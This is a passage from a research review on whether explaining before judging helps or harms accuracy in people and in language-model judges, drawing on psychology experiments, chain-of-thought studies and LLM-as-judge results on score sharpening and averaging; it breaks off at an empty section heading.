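These results don't depend on expert opinion about beer, because an irrelevant third option shouldn't change a preference between the other two. They also show that people can change their choices before they write any reasons. Similarly, Chiang and Lee suspect that a model asked for an explanation picks a rating that is easier to explain. Suppose a judge ranks three answers, and answer C is a flawed copy of answer B. The judge can easily write that B is better than C, but that doesn't help decide whether B is better than A.

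### A test that found no effect

Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to help on one task and harm on another, as McMackin and Slovic had found, but their two experiments showed neither effect. Participants estimated the toxicity of pictured bugs from four features, such as the length of the legs and the number of spots. In the first experiment, with 144 participants, toxicity depended on products of the features. People can do this task well by remembering similar bugs, and a shift to weighing the features separately should make them less accurate. In the second, with 110 participants, toxicity was a weighted sum,

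y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄,

so weighing the features should work well.

Each participant estimated the toxicity of 25 bugs on a scale from 0 to 50, ten times per bug, and learned the correct value after every estimate. In 20 of these 250 trials, chosen at random, participants in the justification group had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs without feedback or explanations. The typical error on the new bugs was 6.2 for the justification group and 5.5 for the control group in the first experiment, and 6.2 and 5.8 in the second.

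To interpret these small differences, Hoffmann and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. In the first experiment, the new-bug errors were about 5.6 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. In the second, they were about 11 times as likely if justification had no effect as if it helped. Justification did not make participants more likely to weigh the features separately in either experiment. The quality of their reasons was also almost unrelated to their accuracy.

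Explaining an estimate slightly lowered participants' confidence, measured right afterward by how far they expected to be from the correct value. In the bug task, confidence fell but accuracy stayed the same. Wilson and LaFleur, by contrast, found that giving reasons made students more overconfident when they predicted their own behavior.

The design limits what we can infer from this null result about a judge that explains first. Participants gave each estimate before they explained it, so the explanation could only affect later estimates. They also explained just 8% of their training estimates, and the feedback after every trial could correct any bad habit that explaining encouraged. The experiments are good evidence that occasional justification has little effect on people who are learning from correct answers, but weaker evidence about people who have to write their reasons first and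 never learn whether their judgment was right.

### When explanations and counter-reasons help

The best-established benefit of explaining is that it helps people learn. Students who explain worked examples to themselves tend to learn more from them. A 2018 meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues found that prompting students to do this improved their learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with prompts would do better than about 71% of students without them. But these studies mostly measure what students know afterward, and a reward model doesn't learn from its critiques in this way because its parameters normally stay fixed while it scores answers. The closer comparison is with studies in which explaining improves performance on the problem at hand. In a 1962 experiment that Sieck and colleagues describe, people solved the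 Tower of Hanoi puzzle better when they had to give a reason for each move.

The kind of reason also matters. In their first experiment on overconfidence, Koriat and colleagues asked 73 people questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For one set of questions, participants chose an answer and gave the probability that it was correct. For another, they first filled in a table of reasons for and against each answer. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points without the table and by 2.8 points with it. The gap narrowed partly because confidence fell and partly because accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant.

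In a second experiment, two hundred people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each before stating their confidence. Calibration error here is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the share of correct answers at that confidence level.

| Reasons requested | Excess confidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
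|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One against it | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Only the improvement in calibration from writing a reason against the answer was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in this group for writing mostly supporting reasons, which weakens even this result because it leaves out the people who found it hardest to argue against themselves.

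Koriat and colleagues had expected that asking people for a supporting reason would change little, because people already look for support without being asked. In *Option fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) propose a mechanism for this in which people first notice which option seems more familiar, then search their memory for an explanation of why it is true.

People may also just need more time to think. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) tested this with 1,706 participants and 12 statistical problems that have tempting wrong answers. One problem describes Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

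Participants who answered at their own pace got 58.9% of the problems right. Those told to give their first answer as fast as possible got 52.2%, and those told to reflect deeply got 61.6%. Rushing clearly lowered accuracy, but the gain from reflection was small, and it was no longer significant once Lawson and colleagues controlled for how well participants understood the relevant statistical rules beforehand. A study that compared only the fast and reflective groups would have found a difference of 9.4 points and could have attributed all of it to reflection.

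The choice of baseline matters just as much for a reward model. A model that must print its score immediately can't work through the answer first, as people answering at their own pace can, so it may be more like the people in the fast group. Writing a critique could then improve its scores by giving it more computation, whatever the quality of the reasons in the critique.

Participants in Lawson and colleagues' study did not have to write reasons, so the study tests reflection separately from justification. Performance depended heavily on relevant knowledge. At least a day before the main test, participants had answered two simple questions about each statistical rule. In the group that worked at its own pace, those who got neither question right solved 26.5% of the harder problems on the same rule, compared with 68.5% for those who got both right. Yet the instruction to reflect did not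 help people who knew the rule any more than it helped the others.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists who ask people to think aloud want them to say whatever comes to mind while working. Asking people to explain also requires them to produce reasons that might not otherwise have come up. Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, make this distinction in their study of choices between photographs. Their participants had to connect a preference with what they saw, which took more than reporting their inner speech.

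In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants, Mark Fox, K. Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested whether thinking aloud affects performance differently from describing or explaining one's thoughts. Each study compared people who spoke while they worked with people who did the same task in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with an average correlation of −0.03. Instructions to describe or explain one's thoughts improved performance on average. Both kinds of instruction tended to make people slower.

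The average improvement is compatible with the jam and analogy studies, because an average over many tasks can hide harm on some of them. Thinking aloud may also do harm on some tasks. In a 1998 experiment that Sieck and colleagues describe, people who talked aloud were less likely to find an analogous story among those they had read earlier.

The distinction also applies to the text that a judge writes before its score. A critique resembles an explanation, since the judge is prompted to write an assessment that supports a verdict. A reasoning trace in thinking mode looks more like thinking aloud, but people's speech accompanies thinking that would go on anyway, whereas a model's trace is part of the computation that leads to its answer. So the finding that thinking aloud has little effect on people is no reason to expect a trace to have little effect on a model.

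### Conditions that predict help or harm

Having to justify a judgment seems to help when people can put the relevant evidence into words and to hurt when they can't. This fits the crossover that McMackin and Slovic found, the benefit of giving reasons for moves in a puzzle, and the loss of discrimination in the analogy study. The main evidence against it is the bug experiments, which found neither the expected harm nor the expected benefit, but participants explained too seldom and too late for a strong test. If the same pattern holds for reward models, critiques should help more with proofs and code than with humor or style.

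Asking for counter-reasons has more direct support, because Koriat and colleagues varied the kind of reason while keeping the questions the same. It is also the easiest condition to create, since it only requires changing the prompt. The benefit they found was modest and concerned confidence, so it matters more when a developer uses the judge's probabilities than when they use only its ranking of answers.

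Expertise is harder to assess. Leisti and Häkkinen describe how Koen Dijkstra and colleagues divide it into two parts, practical experience and knowledge that a person can put into words.

| | Can state relevant knowledge | Cannot state it |
|---|---|---|
| Much practical experience | No effect | Harm |
| Little practical experience | Help | No effect |

According to this scheme, experts can describe their intuitions accurately, so explaining doesn't disturb them, and complete novices have no good intuitions to lose. The people at risk have learned to judge well from experience but can't say how they do it. This group could include the students in the poster study who had taken few art courses, if they had picked up a feeling for art elsewhere. But the scheme is easy to fit to known results, because the same students can be called novices or experienced judges depending on how explaining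 affected their judgments.

Leisti and Häkkinen's own experiments suggest that the effect of explaining also changes with practice. Students chose between slightly degraded versions of the same photograph, which differed in blur, noise, color or brightness. The experiments measured inconsistency by counting loops, in which a student preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Explaining did not make choices more consistent when the task was completely new, but it helped students develop stable preferences over time. This benefit also fits the idea that explanations work best when the evidence is easy to describe, because the differences between the photographs were small but easy to name, unlike those between paintings.

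A reward model could fall into more than one part of the scheme. Its training data includes textbooks and reviews that state what makes an answer good, which should help it write useful critiques. But if developers also train it on pairs marked only with the preferred answer, it can learn to recognize good answers without learning any reasons for them. For those answers, its immediate verdict may be better than any justification it can write, and in that case the scheme predicts that an explanation will do harm.

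## Human tasks where thinking hurts, given to language models

If explaining hurts people on certain tasks, it might hurt language models on the same ones. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tested this idea on six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate. The researchers built much larger versions of these tasks and gave each to several language models, prompting them either to give only the answer or to write a chain of thought first.

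Three models attempted all six tasks: OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each cell below gives the result for answering directly, then with a chain of thought. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the vehicle task, where they are the average number of passes a model needed to learn a list, so lower is better.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
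|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 50 | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Faces | 20 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Vehicles with exceptions (passes) | – | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Inconsistent statements (largest set) | 50 | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 |
| Tilted glasses | 25 | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Apartments (closest choices) | 25 | 47 → 45 | 35 → 50 | 50 → 62 |

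Chain of thought did clear harm on the first three tasks and had mixed effects on the others.

### Letter strings and faces

The letter strings test implicit statistical learning, in which people pick up a pattern without being able to state it. Each string comes from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to finish spells a string. The models received 15 strings from a grammar and had to classify a new string as following the same rules or not. Half of the new strings broke the rules by one letter. Across 100 grammars and 4,400 questions, chain of thought lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 23.1 percentage points for seven of the eight models tested both with and without it.

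The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose built-in reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off, scored 57.7% on 440 of the questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly. Reasoning probably accounts for most of the gap, because GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0% to 62.5% on a sample of that size when it reasoned first.

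In one of its chain-of-thought failures, GPT-4o reasoned logically from a false observation. It wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, and rejected the new string DGBDQC because it had six. Only six of the 15 examples had seven letters, and DGBDQC followed the grammar. A prompt that told GPT-4o to look at pairs of adjacent letters, which are a good guide to this kind of grammar, raised its chain-of-thought accuracy only from 64.4% to 68.4%.

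In the face task, a model saw a computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five pictures. All five fit the same verbal description, including hair type and eye color. Chain of thought lowered the scores of all six models tested, although two scored worse than guessing both with and without it. This resembles verbal overshadowing in people, but the models had access to the pictures throughout, so forgetting can't explain their errors.

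In one of Liu and colleagues' checks, chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32% over 100 problems, even though the five people had different descriptions and words could tell them apart. The drop was larger than in the main test. This fits badly with their suggestion that words are poorly suited to describing small differences between faces, and it suggests that chain of thought interfered with the comparison of images in some other way.

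### Rules with exceptions

The vehicle task comes from research on how explaining affects learning. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, asked 240 people to learn whether each of ten vehicles was a "Dax" or a "Kez". Every vehicle had its own color, so people could succeed by memorizing colors. They could also notice that one category suited cold climates and the other warm ones. This pattern was perfect for half of the participants and had two exceptions for the rest. After learning each vehicle's category, some participants explained aloud why it might belong there, while others said whatever they were thinking.

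When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers failed to get all ten vehicles right within 15 passes, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Both groups talked, so speech alone can't account for the difference. Explainers later knew more about the climate features and less about the colors. In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, and explaining again increased errors when the patterns had exceptions. When the patterns had no exceptions, explaining didn't significantly affect learning in either experiment.

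Williams and colleagues argue that a good explanation shows how a case fits a broad pattern. Asking people "why" therefore leads them to look for such patterns and pay less attention to the details of individual cases. This usually helps them learn, but it makes them overgeneralize when the pattern has exceptions.

Liu and colleagues replaced the colors with license plates and called the categories A and B. They also moved the reasoning. Their models reasoned before each guess, whereas people had explained after hearing the answer. Four vehicles from one of their lists show where the errors come from:

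| License plate | Description | Correct class | Class according to the climate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | A | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | A | B |
| F78QRS | Heavily insulated | B | A |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | B | B |

The other six vehicles fit the rule that cold-climate vehicles are in class A, so the rule classifies eight out of ten correctly. On the first pass, the model has never seen any of the plates, so a rule is the best it can do. After that, its input contains every plate with its correct class. A model that looks up D56KLM will correctly answer A, but one that first reasons that a jungle vehicle is built for warm climates will answer B, and it will repeat the mistake on every pass for as long as it reasons this way.

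GPT-4o's results fit this account. On the first pass, it did better with a chain of thought than without one. When it answered directly, it reached a perfect score on the second or third pass, but with a chain of thought it still got only about eight out of ten after 15 passes.

The problem was what the model reasoned about. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to check whether it had seen the same license plate before and ignore the other features, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without a chain of thought. A vaguer instruction to focus on the license plate helped much less, and the model learned the full list in only 11 of 30 trials with a chain of thought. In terms of the mixture over critiques, the error came from which chains of thought the model tended to write, and its answers followed from them.

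### The rule and the tasks that did not fit

Liu and colleagues propose that chain of thought is likely to hurt a model's performance on a task if verbal thinking hurts people's performance on it and the human limitation responsible also applies to the model. People and models could both overgeneralize from a pattern, for example. But models don't share people's short memory for what they have just read, because a model's input still contains the text.

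They use the second condition to explain the three tasks that had mixed results. In one, the model judged whether two statements could both be true, such as "If it rains, then it is always the case that the street gets wet" and "It rains, but it is not the case that the street gets wet." People without training in logic get worse at spotting such contradictions after they explain how the second statement could be true. Language models have seen a great deal of formal logic. On the largest set of statements, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 40 points and raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 55.6% to 81.6%. But Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about four and five points, which training in logic doesn't explain.

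In another task, the models saw a picture of two differently shaped glasses and had to choose how full the second should be so that both would pour at the same angle. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. Models presumably have no motor imagery for verbal reasoning to disrupt. Chain of thought made no significant difference to any of the five models tested, but with only 100 problems, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

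The last task was to choose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. The prompt gave the value of each statement to the tenant, so a model could just add them up. Chain of thought mostly helped, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with it, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

The second condition is easy to apply after the fact, because anyone can call a limitation shared if the model did worse and not shared if it didn't. Liu and colleagues had reasons for expecting each result, but they acknowledge that changing the tasks to suit models may have removed the harm from thinking. A language-model agent with limited memory might do worse on the apartment task if it deliberated.

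They also checked whether human failures predict model failures better than chance. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chain of thought, and none had as large an average drop in accuracy as their own 50 results. This probably overstates the evidence, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and so are far from independent. The 50 results also include the comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o and three large drops caused by Llama's missing answers. Because the check pools all six tasks, it supports only the first condition.

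### Human effects that may not be real

The first condition is that thinking hurts people's performance, and on the apartment task it probably doesn't. That task comes from Dijksterhuis's work on unconscious thought, which compared deliberation with distraction. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) combined 61 results on choices of this kind. Only 16 were statistically significant, with 12 favoring distraction and four favoring deliberation.

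On average, distraction outperformed deliberation by 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.26. However, the significant results favoring distraction came from small studies, and small studies that favored deliberation to the same degree were largely missing, as one would expect if journals had tended to reject them. After a standard correction that fills in the missing results, the average fell to 0.018, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.14.

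Nieuwenstein and colleagues also ran an experiment with 399 students under the conditions the theory's supporters considered most favorable, and found no significant difference between deliberation and distraction. Students allowed to deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. The researchers suspect that people make up their minds while reading the descriptions, so what they do afterward hardly matters.

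Scientific American reported that Dijksterhuis rejected the meta-analysis, arguing that it would have reached a different conclusion if it had included all the earlier experiments. It did leave out studies of other tasks, such as creativity and moral judgment, but these have little bearing on choosing an apartment. If deliberation doesn't hurt people on this task, the models' improvement needs no special explanation based on memory.

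The evidence for the other human effects varies. Liu and colleagues note that only some studies of artificial grammars found that looking for rules hurts people's performance. Williams and colleagues found the effect of explaining on exceptions in both of their experiments, but the key statistical tests only just met the usual threshold. This makes it less certain that people and models fail for the same reasons, though it doesn't change the results for models.

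### Newer reasoning models

The models in these experiments date from 2024, and developers have since trained many models specifically to reason at length. Later studies test some of these newer models on related tasks, but none repeats the original six tasks.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had models read short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and work out the rules. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. These were different models, and some of the reasoning models were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

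To explain how reasoning could hurt, Jin and colleagues describe it as a series of corrections to a belief:

e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_{k−1} − γ_k ε_k.

Here e_k is the error after step k, γ_k is how far the step moves the belief, α_k is how well the step addresses what is still wrong, and ε_k is random noise. If γ is 0.5 and α is 0.8, a step removes 40% of the error, apart from noise. If α is instead −0.2, the step increases the error by 10%. If a model's reasoning steps keep returning to which climate a vehicle suits, α would be close to zero, and further steps would add only noise. The formula shows how more reasoning can make an answer worse, but it is an idealization and doesn't show how often this happens.

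*The Curse of CoT* (2025) compares direct answering with chain-of-thought prompting on nine benchmarks in which a model has to infer a pattern from examples. Direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate on average, and the gap widened with more examples. The main experiment left out models like o1, which cannot answer directly.

Models with a thinking mode allow a cleaner test, and their results are mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests simple operations on letters, such as recognizing palindromes. Thinking lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B when it was given one example and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that thinking makes the Qwen3 models less accurate, even on questions chosen to induce overthinking. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models trained to think did better than ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks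 but worse on LogiQA2. The paper attributes the worse result to pattern matching, but that description doesn't fit well with a test made up of logic questions.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning generally weakens the associations a model has learned from statistics, which could explain the harm on letter strings. If it does, it should also weaken stereotypes. They measured how often a model pairs words in a stereotyped way, such as men's names with careers, on a scale from −1 to 1. Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18 but made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It produced no similar reduction for non-social words such as "cause", which sounds neutral but often appears near words for bad things. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken learned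 associations in general.

### From these tasks to grading answers

The six tasks suggest where explaining might hurt a judge, but none involves grading an answer, so only experiments on judging can show whether it does. For example, writing a critique could make a judge rely too heavily on a rule that is usually right, such as "answers with more detailed steps are better", and so mark down a short correct proof.

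The vehicle task gives less reason to worry about chain of thought in judges than its average results suggest. Chain of thought did the most harm when the model had already seen the correct label for the same vehicle and only needed to look it up. A judge usually grades answers it has never seen. That is closer to the first pass through the list, where reasoning from a general rule helped GPT-4o.

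## Prompting an ordinary model to explain before it scores

To test how explaining first affects grading, researchers can give a judge the same answers under two prompts, one asking for a critique before the score and the other for the score alone. The test needs no training, so researchers have run it on many models, with conflicting results. Explanations looked clearly helpful in 2023, but a broader comparison in 2025 found that they often made judges less accurate. The results conflict partly because the studies used different methods to turn the judge's output into a score.

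### Explaining before or after the rating

Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) rate news summaries for qualities such as coherence and fluency, and conversational replies for qualities such as naturalness and use of the facts provided. One prompt required only a number. A second contained the same question but left the form of the reply open. A third required a rating followed by an explanation, and a fourth required an analysis followed by a rating. For each text, they sampled 20 replies, averaged the ratings, and measured how well the averages correlated with human ratings. The table shows the mean correlation across the four qualities rated for each kind of text.

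| Prompt | News summaries | Conversation replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Open form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Analyzing first gave the highest correlations, but about half of its advantage over the number-only prompt came from something other than analysis. ChatGPT usually answered the open prompt with just a number, yet those numbers agreed with people's ratings much better than those it gave when the prompt required a number. If we compared only the top and bottom rows, we would wrongly attribute the whole gain to analysis.

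The order of rating and explanation mattered less. Analyzing first gave the higher correlation on seven of the eight qualities. By rank correlation, however, each order did better on two of the four summary qualities. Chiang and Lee concluded that neither order was clearly better.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the opposite result for OLMo2-32B, an open model that graded short pieces of generated text from 0 to 2. Its scores agreed better with human annotations when it gave them before the explanation. Since the researchers needed only the scores, they could also stop the model early, which shortened each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. The evidence on order is limited and mixed, and gives no strong reason to think these judges scored better because they could read their own critiques.

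### The printed score and the mean

In their study of the judgment distribution, Wang and colleagues tested four judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained to evaluate answers. They used two versions of each prompt, one asking for a short explanation before the verdict and the other for an immediate verdict. The judges either scored answers from 1 to 9, singly or in pairs, or named the better of two. The test pairs came from RewardBench and from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. From MT-Bench, the researchers used the 1,132 pairs on which all human judges agreed. A correct verdict earned one point and a tie half a point.

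The researchers also read each verdict in two ways, using either the most likely score, which a judge normally prints, or the mean of the judgment distribution. When the judge was asked to name the better answer, taking the mean meant averaging its probabilities over both orders of the answers before picking a winner. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on RewardBench, first with an explanation and then without one.

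| Judge | Scoring one answer, most likely score | Scoring one answer, mean | Naming the better answer, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 | 88.6 → 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 |

With the mean, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four judges, two ways of scoring (one answer or two per prompt) and five sets of pairs (the four RewardBench sections and MT-Bench). Most of the 30 came from the small judges. When scoring one answer at a time, Llama and Prometheus did better without explanations on all five sets, while GPT-4o did better with them on three.

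Removing the explanation raised pointwise accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the mean was used as the score, but by only 1.4 points when the most likely score was used. For GPT-4o, explaining first raised accuracy by about a point with the printed scores but lowered it slightly with the mean. This dependence on how the score is read limits what earlier studies can show. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of many evaluation protocols by Yixin Liu and colleagues, which also found that a chain of thought can hurt a judge, but that comparison used only the text of the verdicts.

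On RewardBench's Reasoning section, all four judges were more accurate without explanations when they scored single answers and the researchers took the mean. Removing the explanation raised Llama's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9% and Prometheus's from 61.3% to 77.6%. This is surprising, because if explanations help when the evidence is easy to put into words, they should help most with mathematics and code. But the prompt asked for a "short explanation", which leaves little room to check a proof line by line, so the result may apply more to brief comments than to careful verification.

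### Small judges that need the explanation

By contrast, explanations helped small judges choose the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, Prometheus was right 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one. Guessing would give about 50%, so without an explanation it tended to favor the worse answer.

The problem seems to be more with the format than with the ability to judge the answers. Without any explanation, Prometheus reached 80.9% on the same pairs when it scored both answers in one prompt, and 81.6% when it scored each answer alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers at once requires a more capable judge, and that giving each answer its own score serves as an intermediate step. Explaining first helped all three small judges name a winner, but changing the format helped more. They were more accurate when they scored single answers without explaining than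 when they explained and then named a winner.

### Sharpening

Wang and colleagues argue that explaining first harms small judges' pointwise scoring through an effect they call sharpening. Before writing a critique, a judge may spread its probability across several scores. Afterward, the probability tends to concentrate on the score that the critique supports. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgment distribution averaged 0.82 points without an explanation and 0.31 with one. Llama's fell from 0.81 to 0.48. Sharpening narrows the range of likely scores for one answer, whereas the flattening seen in people who rated many attributes brings the scores of different options closer together.

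The mixture over critiques shows where the spread goes. Let m(c) be the judge's mean score after it writes critique c, and let μ be the average of m(c) over all the critiques it might write. Any score s then differs from μ by

s − μ = (s − m(c)) + (m(c) − μ).

Square both sides and average over all critiques and scores. The cross term, 2(s − m(c))(m(c) − μ), averages to zero, because for any given critique the scores above m(c) balance those below it. This leaves

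Var(s) = E[Var(s | c)] + Var(m(c)).

E[Var(s | c)] is the average variance in the score that remains after the judge has written a critique. Var(m(c)) is the variance that comes from differences between critiques. A single critique shows only the variance within it, so the score can look certain even when other critiques would lead to different scores.

Suppose a judge writes either a favorable or a critical comment on an answer before scoring it. After a favorable comment, it gives a score of 8 with probability 0.9 and 7 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 7.9. After a critical comment, it gives 6 with probability 0.9 and 7 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 6.1. Answer A is better than answer B, and the judge's comments partly reflect this, since they are favorable 40% of the time for A and only 20% for B.

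If the judge always writes its most likely comment, as the judges in this study roughly did by choosing the most likely token at each step, it criticizes both answers. Both then have a most likely score of 6 and a mean of 6.1, so they tie on either reading. Now suppose that the judge's immediate distribution, before any comment, matches its mixture over comments. The means are then

A: 0.4 × 7.9 + 0.6 × 6.1 = 6.82

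B: 0.2 × 7.9 + 0.8 × 6.1 = 6.46

and A wins. For answer A, the variance within critiques is 0.09 and the variance between them is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.8² = 0.78, so a single critique hides about 90% of the total. The most likely score would hide the difference even without an explanation, because it is 6 for both answers. The judge has to answer immediately and the developer has to read the mean.

The example assumes that the immediate distribution matches the mixture, which need not be true of real models. Still, the tie rates that Wang and colleagues report fit this account well. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs without an explanation and 27% with one. But explaining made ties harder to break correctly, with the mean favoring the better answer on 69% of tied pairs without an explanation and 60% with one.

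Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the benefit of using the mean. A tie earns half a point, so breaking ties in 35% of pairs and getting 69% of them right should add 0.35 × (69 − 50), or about 6.7 points. The actual gain was 7.1. With explanations, the same calculation gives 2.7 points, and the actual gain was 3.1. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that two different judgment distributions can have the same discrete score but different means.

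A finer scale, which might reduce ties, gave mixed results. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99, its accuracy using the mean was 87.4% with explanations and 86.7% without them, reversing the small difference on the nine-point scale. But OpenAI's interface reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, which covered over 99% of the probability after an explanation and about 88% without one. The means calculated without explanations therefore left out more of the distribution. Llama's probabilities were fully available, and on the finer scale it still did better without explanations (79.3%) than with them (75.9%).

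### Accuracy and overconfidence

Sharpening can also make a judge's probabilities less accurate even as the judge picks the better answer more often. When GPT-4o named the better answer on MT-Bench, explaining first raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%, but it also raised the average squared difference between the judge's prediction and the human verdict from 0.101 to 0.136. Confident mistakes add the most to this error. Giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.95 adds an error of about 0.90, compared with 0.36 for a probability of 0.6. Explaining first may therefore help when the judge only has to pick a winner but hurt when a training method uses its probabilities as rewards.

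Swapping the order of the two answers on RewardBench changed GPT-4o's preference by an average of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, both with and without explanations. But the average squared change was 0.083 with explanations and 0.037 without. Squaring shrinks partial changes but leaves changes of 0 or 1 the same, so the changes with explanations must have been almost entirely complete reversals. Without explanations, the judge more often shifted its probability partway, so averaging the results from the two orders could still show which answer it preferred.

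GPT-4o also became less accurate when it wrote out intermediate verdicts. When asked to rank six answers on RM-Bench, it ordered 69.4% of pairs correctly if it produced the ranking directly and 61.7% if it first compared every pair. On MT-Bench, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.5%. The comparisons contained no reasons, so this doesn't test explanations, but it suggests that even directly relevant text written before a verdict can make the verdict less accurate.

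### Averaging over several critiques

Wang and colleagues tried one prompt per setting and one critique per judgment. If the problem is that a single critique doesn't show how much critiques vary, averaging the scores from several should recover much of what was lost. The average of m(c) over n independent critiques has variance Var(m(c)) / n, so it approaches μ as n grows.

In the invented example, a judge that draws one random comment per answer ranks A above B only 60% of the time, counting a tie as half. This rises to about 75% with five comments per answer and about 92% with 20. Averaging reduces the randomness from sampling comments, but it can't correct a judge that tends to write misleading ones, because μ itself would then be wrong.

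Chiang and Lee averaged 20 replies for every text, so their explain-first ratings included much of the variation between critiques. This averaging may help reconcile the 2023 and 2025 results, but the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested averaging more directly. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5, with or without writing feedback first, on a benchmark that supplies detailed criteria and a reference answer for each task. The researchers compared a single score, produced by always taking the most likely token, with the mean of five sampled scores, and repeated the test with parts of the prompt removed. The table gives correlations with human scores.

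| Prompt includes | One score, explained | One score, direct | Mean of five, explained | Mean of five, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.635 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.664 |
| Criteria only | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.571 | 0.507 | 0.591 | 0.570 |
| Neither | 0.466 | 0.378 | 0.487 | 0.422 |

With the full prompt, a single explained score did worse (0.635) than the mean of five direct scores (0.664). Averaging five explained scores closed the gap but didn't beat the direct scores. When a judge has clear criteria, several critiques seem to recover roughly the information that direct scores already contain.

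Averaging critiques takes far more tokens than averaging direct scores. OLMo2-32B is reported to use 150 tokens per critique and 10 per direct score, so five critiques take 750 tokens and five direct scores take 50. If the model's interface reveals its probabilities, a single 10-token direct reply is enough to compute the mean. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging direct scores when good criteria are available. The difference in tokens matters most in reinforcement learning, which needs new judgments throughout training.

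### Explanations as a substitute for criteria

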